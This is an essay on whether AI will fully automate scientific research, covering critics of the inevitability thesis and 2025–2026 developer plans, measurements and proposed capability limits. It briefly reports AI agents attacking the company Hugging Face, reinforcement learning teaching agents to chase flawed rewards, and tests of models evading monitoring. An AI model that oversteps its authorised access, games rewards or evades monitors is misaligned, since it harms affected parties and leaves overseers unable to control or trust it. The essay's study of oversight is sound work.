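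| Share of the work people do | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

When AI is ten times as fast as people, cutting people's share of the work from 10% to 1% makes a project almost twice as fast. When AI is 100 times as fast, the same cut makes the project more than five times as fast. The speed gained by removing people therefore grows as AI gets faster, which is the best reason to expect that an arrangement that suits everyone today will not last.

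People also limit how many projects can run at once, which is the main point of the thousand rooms. If each project needs ten days of a scientist's attention, 1,000 scientists working 200 days a year can handle 20,000 projects a year, however many computers they have.

But *h* need not be 10%. People can lead research without putting in many hours. A director who spends one day setting the direction of a programme that would once have taken 1,000 days does 0.1% of the work. If AI does the rest 100 times as fast, her day reduces the speed-up only from 100 to 91. It is harder to judge results only occasionally, because the faster AI works, the more results there are to judge. People would have to examine a sample, rely on automatic checks, or decide beforehand which kinds of result they must review. They could still lead this way, but with less control than scientists have now.

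The formula also divides all work between people and AI, which leaves out the time laboratories spend waiting for natural processes. Suppose a biology project takes 100 days: 60 for growing cells, 30 for analysis that AI can speed up 100-fold, and 10 for human decisions. With AI doing the analysis, the project takes 70.3 days. If AI makes the decisions too, it takes 60.4. Removing people saves 9.9 days, as in the first example, but that is 14% of the remaining time instead of 91%, so there is less pressure to remove them.

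People contribute more than speed, but the formula counts every finished project as equally valuable. In the first example, full automation finishes nearly 11 times as many projects as the mixed team, so the team produces more total value only if human direction makes the average project at least 11 times as valuable. That is hard to achieve in a field where most projects are sound, but easier where an unsupervised system might pursue thousands of trivial questions or where one bad project could do great harm. And if people ought to decide because they have to live with the consequences, their involvement has value that a count of finished projects leaves out.

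### Wheels, solar panels and scarce researchers

The fullest reply came from Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company developing AI for individual users, so he too has a product to promote. His title refers to the theologian John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved or damned. Drago thinks Barnett and colleagues treat technology as similarly predetermined, which leaves nobody to blame.

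Drago first points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although they had slaves who could have pushed carts. The Incas used llamas to carry loads but not to pull anything. He adds that the Romans' durable concrete was lost for nearly two millennia. These cases show that not every society finds and uses the efficient solution. They are weak evidence that a society can refuse a decisive advantage, because the Aztecs had no neighboring rival with carts. Their empire fell within two years of a technologically stronger rival's arrival, though smallpox, steel and local allies had far more to do with it than wheels.

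Solar power is a better example. Barnett and colleagues say that people can choose between sources of energy because good substitutes exist. Drago answers that for a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors paid for solar panels before they were competitive, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as production grew, and solar power now competes with coal on cost. (Drago says renewables produce close to half of the world's electricity. That is roughly their share of generating capacity, but they produce nearer a third of the electricity.) Whether a technology has a substitute may therefore depend on earlier investment, but the third step of the argument treats it as a fact of nature.

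The comparison does not hold for a laboratory that wants results without paying scientists. A solar panel can replace a coal plant because both deliver the same electricity. Subsidies could make AI that assists people much better and cheaper, but it would still need a scientist to use it, so it could not replace AI that works without one.

Drago thinks the very few researchers who can advance the most capable AI systems could change what gets built if they chose to work on tools that assist others. He cites a reported offer of a billion dollars to one of them, who turned it down. He also finds it odd that Mechanize has to recruit for something inevitable, just as Marx wrote a pamphlet to stir up a revolution he considered certain. That criticism fails because Barnett and colleagues are recruiting to make automation come sooner, and it's consistent to want an inevitable thing early. The point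 about scarcity is sound but may not remain so, because each research task that AI agents complete unaided no longer requires one of these researchers.

Drago also predicts a "countermarket". As companies automate jobs, millions of people will want tools that keep them competitive, and firms that serve so many customers will learn and improve quickly. He recommends AI that is trained on one person's knowledge and works in that person's interest, AI that small groups can run on their own computers, and very powerful systems for narrow purposes, such as AlphaFold. He admits that this has to happen soon, since people who have lost their incomes cannot buy anything. That is a serious weakness, because people would need the tools most when they could least afford them. In science the countermarket would be small from the start, because research budgets come from governments, foundations and companies,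 which pay for findings and not for keeping scientists competitive.

His charge that the thesis cannot be falsified is partly right. If every technology that spread counts as decisive, and every abandoned one as not decisive or not yet decisive, no history could contradict the claim. The treatment of cloning comes close to this. But Barnett and colleagues could fix this by saying in advance how large an advantage has to be and how long people can resist it. They might make a testable prediction, for example that once AI alone can produce new drugs at a tenth of the cost of a human-led team, no major drug company will still use human-led teams ten years later. Without a threshold or a date, the thesis offers little guidance to anyone making decisions this decade.

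Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher in Prague, raised a different objection. Barnett and colleagues assume that humanity will keep acting as separate competitors, but he pointed out that its ability to coordinate could change. A civilisation able to coordinate could choose its technologies deliberately. He saw a race between people who build AI that strengthens human coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

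This is a more fundamental logical objection than the wheels or the solar panels. The third step depends on rivals adopting whatever one party refuses, and an enforceable agreement among them could prevent that. But the objection is much weaker as a forecast. Kulveit believes that humanity is becoming more capable of deliberate action, but such a trend might take a century to matter, while AI developers expect to automate research within years. Nuclear weapons agreements took decades to negotiate, and those weapons were far easier to count than AI systems.

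### Three older accounts of determinism

Scholars had argued over most of this before. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that technologies appear in a fixed sequence. His grounds, which include the founders' own, were that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500), and that experts can predict its general direction decades in advance. He explained the sequence by arguing that people cannot apply knowledge they don't have, or build a machine until other industries can make its parts. James Watt's steam engine, for example, needed accurately cast iron cylinders as well as a theory of steam.

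But Heilbroner also held that society influences which areas technology advances in. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country because it lacked government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guilds to obstruct it. Heilbroner thought technology seems to run by itself only in a particular period of history, when market forces have unleashed it and the institutions for controlling it are still rudimentary. If he was right, Barnett and colleagues have mistaken a lack of institutions for a law. Kulveit's objection is similar.

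The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that the design of a device can itself distribute power. He rejected what he called naive technological determinism, the idea that technology develops purely by its own logic and then shapes society. He also rejected the opposite habit of looking only at the social and economic system around a machine. Nuclear power, he argued, calls for central control and strict security, while solar power allows local control. By the same reasoning, two AI systems might prove the same theorem and still differ politically, if one reports its choices to a person who can overrule them and the other has no role for such a person. The inevitability argument doesn't address that difference, because it concerns only whether machines will be able to do the work.

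Allan Dafoe has given the most careful defence of determinism. He developed it in academic work published in 2015, before he joined Google DeepMind, where he now leads work on the safety and governance of its most advanced models. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argued that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technologies. He was responding to an old saying that technology forces nobody to do anything but "merely opens the door". On his account, any group may ignore a new technology, but if another group gains an advantage from it, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the second.

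Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gun-making under central control and let it decline. Dafoe goes too far when he says the Japanese forgot how to make guns, since farmers and regional lords kept many of them. But Japan's weapons did fall well behind Europe's for about 200 years, and the country came to no harm because the sea protected it. Japan had made a real choice, but it lasted only until a stronger power forced an end to it. In 1853 an American squadron arrived with steamships and heavy cannon and demanded trade. Within 15 years the Japanese had overthrown the old regime and begun to modernise rapidly.

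Dafoe argues that scholars disagree because they work at different scales. Historians who study how engineers designed one machine find people making decisions, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody chose, and both can be right. His account is also more useful than the founders' because he identifies where the pressure comes from, and so when to expect less of it. He thinks military competition has declined a good deal in modern times.

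The argument suggests different answers for different fields of research. Governments and companies compete fiercely over AI research itself, code-breaking and new drugs, and people who insist on leading that work may well lose to people who let AI lead it. Palaeontologists can choose their own questions without making their country fall behind its rivals. Competition in pure mathematics is mostly for prestige, and mathematicians have some power to decide what earns it.

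### If the end is fixed, is the route worth choosing?

*Water Above the Ocean*, a critique by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts much of the determinist case. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and the critic replies that some water stays in lakes and glaciers high above the sea. The critic also argues that the path matters even when the end is certain. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

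This answers the founders' claim that people can only hasten full automation or wait for it. The founders concede that delay is possible, and a delay has value if people use it to prepare. Delay also does harm, as *Water Above the Ocean* acknowledges. About 60 million people die each year. If automated research could prevent 1% of those deaths, a five-year delay would result in three million preventable deaths.

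A rough calculation shows how much the delay would have to improve the chance of a good transition. Suppose automated research brings the same benefit every year once it begins, and none if the transition goes badly. A five-year delay then loses five years of benefit. If the new era lasts 1,000 years, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good transition by at least half a percentage point. If the era lasts only 50 years, the delay has to raise the chance by at least ten points. The result depends heavily on how much weight one gives to people who will live centuries from now, and on whether anything useful would happen during the delay. If everyone simply waited, the delay would lose lives without improving the chance of a good transition.

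Changing the order in which technologies arrive may require fewer sacrifices than delaying all of them. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt. Designing one doesn't require a car, so someone could have had it ready when cars appeared. Another example is a vaccine developed before an epidemic. In research, developers could perfect ways of checking AI's results before they let AI choose its own experiments.

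Dafoe values the idea but doubts it is easy to carry out. Someone has to identify two technologies that are both within reach and then foresee where each would lead. Even the first step is hard, because anyone who reliably knew what was within reach could make a fortune. The market might also have supplied the safer technology anyway. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, but Dafoe suggests companies might have arrived at it without them about two years later, because customers want AI that does as they ask. He also thinks people exaggerate how far early choices commit a society to one path. He advises looking for safety work that the market would not do in time.

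This standard seems right, and it leaves useful work to do even if Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation is inevitable. Drago points out that Mechanize is itself practising differential development, since it is trying to make AI replace people sooner, before tools that assist them have had time to improve.

The founders' hopes also depend on timing. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett does not conclude that people will starve, and Mechanize expects them to live on investments, government payments and charity. It notes that rich countries already redistribute income on a large scale. But Barnett also wrote that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, which could be bad for them. So full automation would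 be desirable only if reliable institutions for sharing its proceeds survived it, which is a reason to strengthen those institutions beforehand.

### Leaving the path to the market

Some people agree with Mechanize that nobody should obstruct developers, but they start from nearly the opposite premise. They believe governments could steer technology but would do it badly, so the market should steer it instead. This view assumes that technology's path can be changed, because otherwise neither the market nor anyone else would have anything to decide.

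In October 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in technology, published a well-known version, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He insists that people are and always will be the masters of technology, so he is not a determinist. He draws partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and no central authority can collect it. Polanyi had made a similar point about science. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, while the rest goes to everyone else. He argues that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

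The best version of the case compares how markets and regulators handle mistakes. Nobody knows yet whether AI co-scientists or autonomous AI scientists will produce better medicine. In a market, different companies can try each approach, and those that choose wrongly lose their own money. A regulator who chooses wrongly can close off an option for everyone and may never find out, because patients don't know that a forbidden method would have cured them. Approving a harmful product, however, makes the news, so officials will tend to forbid too much. Markets also let people act on different values. A foundation that wants scientists to lead its research can pay for that without persuading everyone else.

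This argument supports experiment, but it does not favour replacing people. Drago's countermarket is also a proposal for private companies. To be consistent, people who believe in markets should also object to taxes that favour machines over workers, as the economists who want to steer AI do.

The case is weakest where one company's mistake would harm everybody, not only the people who made the bet, for instance if an autonomous system designs a dangerous pathogen. It also assumes that many independent companies are placing bets, but very few can afford to train the most capable models. Governments have never left research entirely to the market. They pay for much of it, and every grant programme influences what gets studied.

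Supporters of leaving innovation to the market often speak of "permissionless innovation", meaning that inventors should not need approval in advance. Dotson (2015) discusses it together with technological determinism as an obstacle to democratic control of technology. Both ideas discourage citizens from asking for a say in a technology, either because they believe it is unavoidable or because they believe it's none of their business. Evidence that people have steered technologies before is a good reply to a determinist, but someone who thinks the market should decide can accept that evidence and still ask whether the steering did any good.

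### Whether inevitability excuses anyone

Drago rejects the defense that people who automate research make no difference because somebody else would have done it anyway, and compares it to the excuse of following orders. *Water Above the Ocean* similarly argues that people who speed up automation are not blameless, even if automation is inevitable, because a faster pace leaves society less time to adapt.

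The excuse that automation is inevitable also conflicts with the founders' own reasons for acting. They want to hasten automation because an earlier cure would save people a later one would not. If their work brings the cure forward, it also brings forward any harm from automation, and they share responsibility for both. If it changes nothing, they can't take credit for the lives saved. They also argue, in three short paragraphs, that the benefits of automation far exceed the costs. That argument might justify what they do, but it would have to succeed without relying on inevitability.

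In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that helps separate a good version of the excuse from a bad one. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams doubted that this settles what George should do, because it ignores what the work would mean for George's own commitments. But George has at least some reason to accept, since the weapons would then be developed more slowly. The same reasoning could support a cautious researcher who joins an AI company to make its systems safer than a replacement would. It doesn't support someone who joins to speed the work up, as the more zealous chemist would.

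## October 2025 to December 2026: what the developers say and do

OpenAI's leaders explain their work much as George might have explained taking the job. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company had sought far more computing power than it first planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier of AI research and influence what very capable AI does to the world. He gave a similar reason for directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. Yet he did not think the field should greatly speed up such research, at least in the short term, and he hoped developers would slow down voluntarily. Whether OpenAI resembles George or the more zealous chemist depends on how it uses its position at the frontier.

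### One goal, described twice

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of building an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes the 2028 goal as a system that could conduct research fully autonomously.

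In the plan they published on 8 June 2026, by contrast, Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research "in tandem" with its own researchers by March 2028. They expected people's long-term role to include "deciding what is worth doing".

The Decoder took this as a retreat, though it could not tell whether OpenAI's reasons were technical or social. The wording supports that reading, because a fraction of the research is less than a whole researcher would do, and working in tandem suggests human-led collaboration rather than the autonomous discovery implied by the earlier goal.

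But OpenAI may have kept the goal and only described it more reassuringly. The automated AI researcher was still the first of the company's three goals, with the same date. The human role was not new either. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reported that Pachocki had said in March that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals", and that in the same interview he looked forward to "a whole research lab in a data center". In September OpenAI again reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, this time adding that it would work under human supervision.

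The evidence mostly suggests that OpenAI changed how it describes its goal rather than the goal itself. The June wording does set a lower standard for success, since a company could truthfully report that AI does a significant fraction of its research without having built anything that deserves to be called a researcher. But a laboratory where people set a few goals and machines do everything else would fit both the October and the June wording. The two readings would predict different behaviour only if OpenAI's systems became better than its staff at choosing research directions. A company that had changed its goal would then still leave the choice to people. Altman and Pachocki predict that people will choose research directions, but they do not promise to reserve that role for them.

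### What OpenAI has measured

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an AI "intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment.

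By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for about 25 hours for every eight hours a person worked, or 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. This figure measures running time, and not all of that time produced anything useful, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of research output for each human day. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain.

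OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by phase of research and found that very little of it was high-level planning. It says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. That may well be true, but the share of text is poor evidence for it, because a decision that redirects a month of work can take one sentence, while the code that carries it out runs to thousands of lines. An AI system could therefore lead a programme even if planning made up only 0.1% of what it wrote.

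In November OpenAI published a second set of figures, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which counted tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | $1,500 (September) | $2,400 |
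| Daily use at the 90th percentile | $11,000 (September) | $23,000 |

Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers have learned what agents are good at, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

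In the November report, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea alone but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts come from a small group, and people do not always remember correctly who thought of what, but the accounts suggest that AI had begun to contribute to the design of AI models as well as to the work of building them.

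### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the start-ups

Anthropic has not announced a date for an automated researcher, but it has moved in the same direction. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said in his October 2025 speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that the industry had reached the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI", and argued that the rest of the world deserves a vote on what happens next. A few days before OpenAI's June plan, Anthropic called for developers to have the option of pausing. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

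That month Anthropic also published its own measurements. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), its model Claude had been leading 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and had some part in more than 90% of it. Anthropic was running more than 30,000 research and engineering agents at once. Its monitors had blocked about one in every 47,000 of the agents' decisions, or at least 21,000 out of more than a billion. In one week in July, safety work received 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development.

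Anthropic's 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic estimated a share of all its work and OpenAI estimated a success rate on selected tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made a more independent estimate after Anthropic gave it unusual access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow this down, so readers outside the company cannot judge that part.

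Google DeepMind has mostly presented its systems, such as Co-Scientist, as help for scientists, but its practice is more mixed. In 2025 it reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and improves algorithms, had cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. In December of that year it announced an automated laboratory in Britain where Gemini would direct robots to make and test new materials, with a team of researchers overseeing the work.

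In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, set out the company's position in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. It proposed very capable systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, and rejected an unlimited system with a high degree of autonomy. The proposal limits a system's scope more clearly than it protects scientists, since a system confined to battery chemistry could still choose every experiment in that field.

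Some newer companies have defined themselves by one answer or the other. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati launched in February 2025, said it wanted to build systems that work with people and would not focus only on fully autonomous ones. Periodic Labs, which launched that September with $300 million from investors, set out to build AI scientists and autonomous laboratories for them to run. Investors funded both companies, which is some evidence that the technology doesn't limit developers to one design, though it doesn't show that both kinds of company will survive.

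### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Anthropic had offered its September measurements as a way to track the pace of AI development. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that the leading developers also accept common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word fragment that actually comes next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* fragments is

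*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A perfect predictor of fully predictable text would score zero. On OpenAI's main test, which uses the company's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right fragment a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%, but he cannot name them in advance.

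He saw a need for haste because AI might do for pretraining what it had just done for mathematics. He thought a rush of fundamental advances could come as early as 2027, too fast for research on monitoring to keep up. Developers would therefore agree on a first limit and on what they had to achieve before crossing it, such as finding a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

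On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this a general principle. They wrote that there should be evolving limits on how far AI exceeds people, because even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably acts as people intend, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not specify a first limit or a date. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted that they also left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would have.

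Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He praised OpenAI for sharing its figures but argued that this measure would restrain the wrong models. Reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining, rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it far more capable without improving its predictions. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used, with capability scored on an index that combines many benchmarks.

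| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan added that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach agents to chase scores if the rewards are flawed. He preferred combining capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors working at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor.

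Kaplan is right about a limit based on perplexity alone. Pachocki had listed the same weakness and proposed using other measurements too, so the two disagree less than the exchange suggests. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observed that the nearly three years of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely show on OpenAI's graph.

Perplexity also cannot measure how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models, which were not superintelligent, predicted the next fragment of text better than people did. Society might therefore decide how much smarter than people AI should be and still have no way to measure when it had reached that level.

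A limit on capability also would not settle who leads research. A laboratory could let a system well below the limit run without people, or use one far above it only as an adviser. Of the measures under discussion in December, Kaplan's delay before a model works on its successor addresses this question most directly, because it restricts what the system does and not only how capable it may be.

### How developers steer in practice

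Developers influence the direction of AI through ordinary decisions made long before anyone agrees on a limit, and one of the most powerful is what to train for. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with additional focus, but did not prioritize this because automating AI research and alignment research seemed more urgent. The company therefore chose which science to automate first based on its own strategy, not on what mathematicians or patients needed. Current methods partly constrain this choice because they improve abilities faster when those abilities are easy to measure. This makes it simpler to train a model to finish an experiment than to judge whether the experiment was worth doing.

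Tests also influence the direction of AI development. For more than a year, OpenAI evaluated its models partly by giving them open problems in mathematics. A model that solves such a problem by itself scores at least as well as one that helps a mathematician solve it, and the mathematician's understanding does not count toward the score. Haupt and Brynjolfsson wanted to supplement this kind of measure with joint scores for people and AI.

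The form of a product affects who gives the next instruction. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to scientists as a conversational partner, and counted about 1.3 million people a week using it for advanced science and mathematics (*AI as a Scientific Collaborator*, 2026). Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in *Science at the Frontier* (2026). Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. But when exploring broad directions, they often asked it to propose what to investigate.

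That last habit means AI helps choose the research question even when a scientist types every prompt. All three researchers work for OpenAI or are paid by it. They studied people who had enrolled in its plan for academics, so other scientists may behave differently.

Inside a company, managers decide which models may do which work. On 7 August 2026, when early tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the affected teams used 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models but 17.2% more on other models, which offset about 85% of the loss. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%, and the restriction did little to slow the laboratory as a whole. OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally shift to whatever uses remain open.

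Developers control when everyone else gets a new ability because they decide when to release it. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a limited group before making it generally available on 9 July 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). The decision was not wholly OpenAI's, since Lawfare later reported that the US government had asked for the limited start.

At the same launch, OpenAI divided the model into three versions at different prices, with Sol for the hardest work and Luna as the cheapest. In the economists' model of tasks, a lower price for machines shifts more tasks from people to software. Price also determines which laboratories can automate. A university scientist who used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in October would spend $480,000 over 200 working days at list prices, and one who matched the 90th percentile would spend $4.6 million. If autonomous research remains this expensive,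 rich companies will do most of it, and universities will have to keep to chatbot conversations, whether or not they prefer them.

### Should the builders decide?

The best argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they know the most. They see what a model can do months before anyone else, and a rule written without that knowledge can do harm. If a regulator had adopted the limit of 0.89, it would have banned the weaker model and permitted the stronger one. Kaplan was well placed to see this because he works with such measurements. Amodei adds that the risks depend heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, a view Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and competition for staff and customers spreads it to the others.

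Knowledge of this kind gives developers a strong claim to advise on how to carry out a decision, but a much weaker claim to make it. An engineer may know better than anyone how high a dam can safely go, but that does not entitle her to decide whether to flood the valley. Similarly, how much of science people should continue to lead depends on what people want and what risks they will accept.

Developers say much the same. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the limits and goals of the most powerful systems should be set democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In November 2026 Altman wrote that society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Few developers openly argue that builders should decide. Developers decide because nobody else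 has yet done so, and each year this continues makes some later choices harder to reverse, as Collingridge would have predicted.

Commercial interest is the most familiar objection. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted him in opposing the company's plan to loosen its nonprofit's control. In October 2025, the same month it announced its research goals, OpenAI completed its conversion into a company with shareholders, though a nonprofit foundation still formally controls it. Such a company may sincerely want people to stay in charge, but it earns more when customers buy more agents. Even the choice of a measure can favour one competitor over another, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a neutral judge of perplexity as a measure.

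Rivalry is harder to overcome than greed because it constrains even people who don't care about money. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was to defend against other people's AI. Kahn called this circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. His objection doesn't apply to a single company, which faces its rivals' systems whatever it does. But if every company reasons this way, each one's defence is part of the danger the others cite, and only an agreement would let them slow down. Altman and Brockman accept this when they say that shared standards would stop cautious developers from losing ground.

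The developers have shown some restraint so far. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Brockman said it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic delayed pretraining new models by six weeks. Such steps cost money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than essays are. However, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies continued to release more advanced models after calling for a slower pace. Altman would not see a contradiction, since he said in September that by pacing he did not mean stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

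Even a company with no rivals and no stake in the outcome would lack a mandate to decide for everyone. When OpenAI published an earlier plan in 2023, the linguist Emily Bender objected that its leaders "think they are positioned to decide what 'benefits all of humanity'", as VentureBeat's *OpenAI has grand ‘plans’ for AGI* reported. Altman has since warned that one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, and Pachocki that a handful of people with a large computer may soon do work that once took thousands of experts. By late 2026 OpenAI was publishing many measurements, which helps outsiders object in time. But they can only object, and InfoCom notes that nobody outside the company can verify its perplexity figures.

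### Whether staff should stay or leave

Employees have influence that the public lacks, because a company cannot do research without them. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon used that influence by resigning from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged others to do the same as Coxon and Robinson in a post entitled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

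A resignation can inform the public, and it deprives the company of the person's skills and reputation. It can also affect what the company says. When Jan Leike, who had led research on controlling very capable AI, left OpenAI in May 2024 and criticised it, Altman and Brockman responded within days by restating their commitment to safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). It is harder to trace what a company does afterwards to one departure. Coxon's resignation drew a surge of public attention to the risks of AI, but it came in the same weeks as Amodei's essay and OpenAI's disclosures, so nobody can say how much of the autumn's talk of limits it caused.

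The case for staying is a version of George's. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but stayed at the company, judging its current models to be low-risk. If everyone with such worries left, the people who worry least would be the ones checking the models. OpenAI reported that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing researchers moved into that work, which they could not have done from outside the company. But this reasoning can justify staying under almost any conditions, so an employee who uses it should be able to name in advance what would make her leave.

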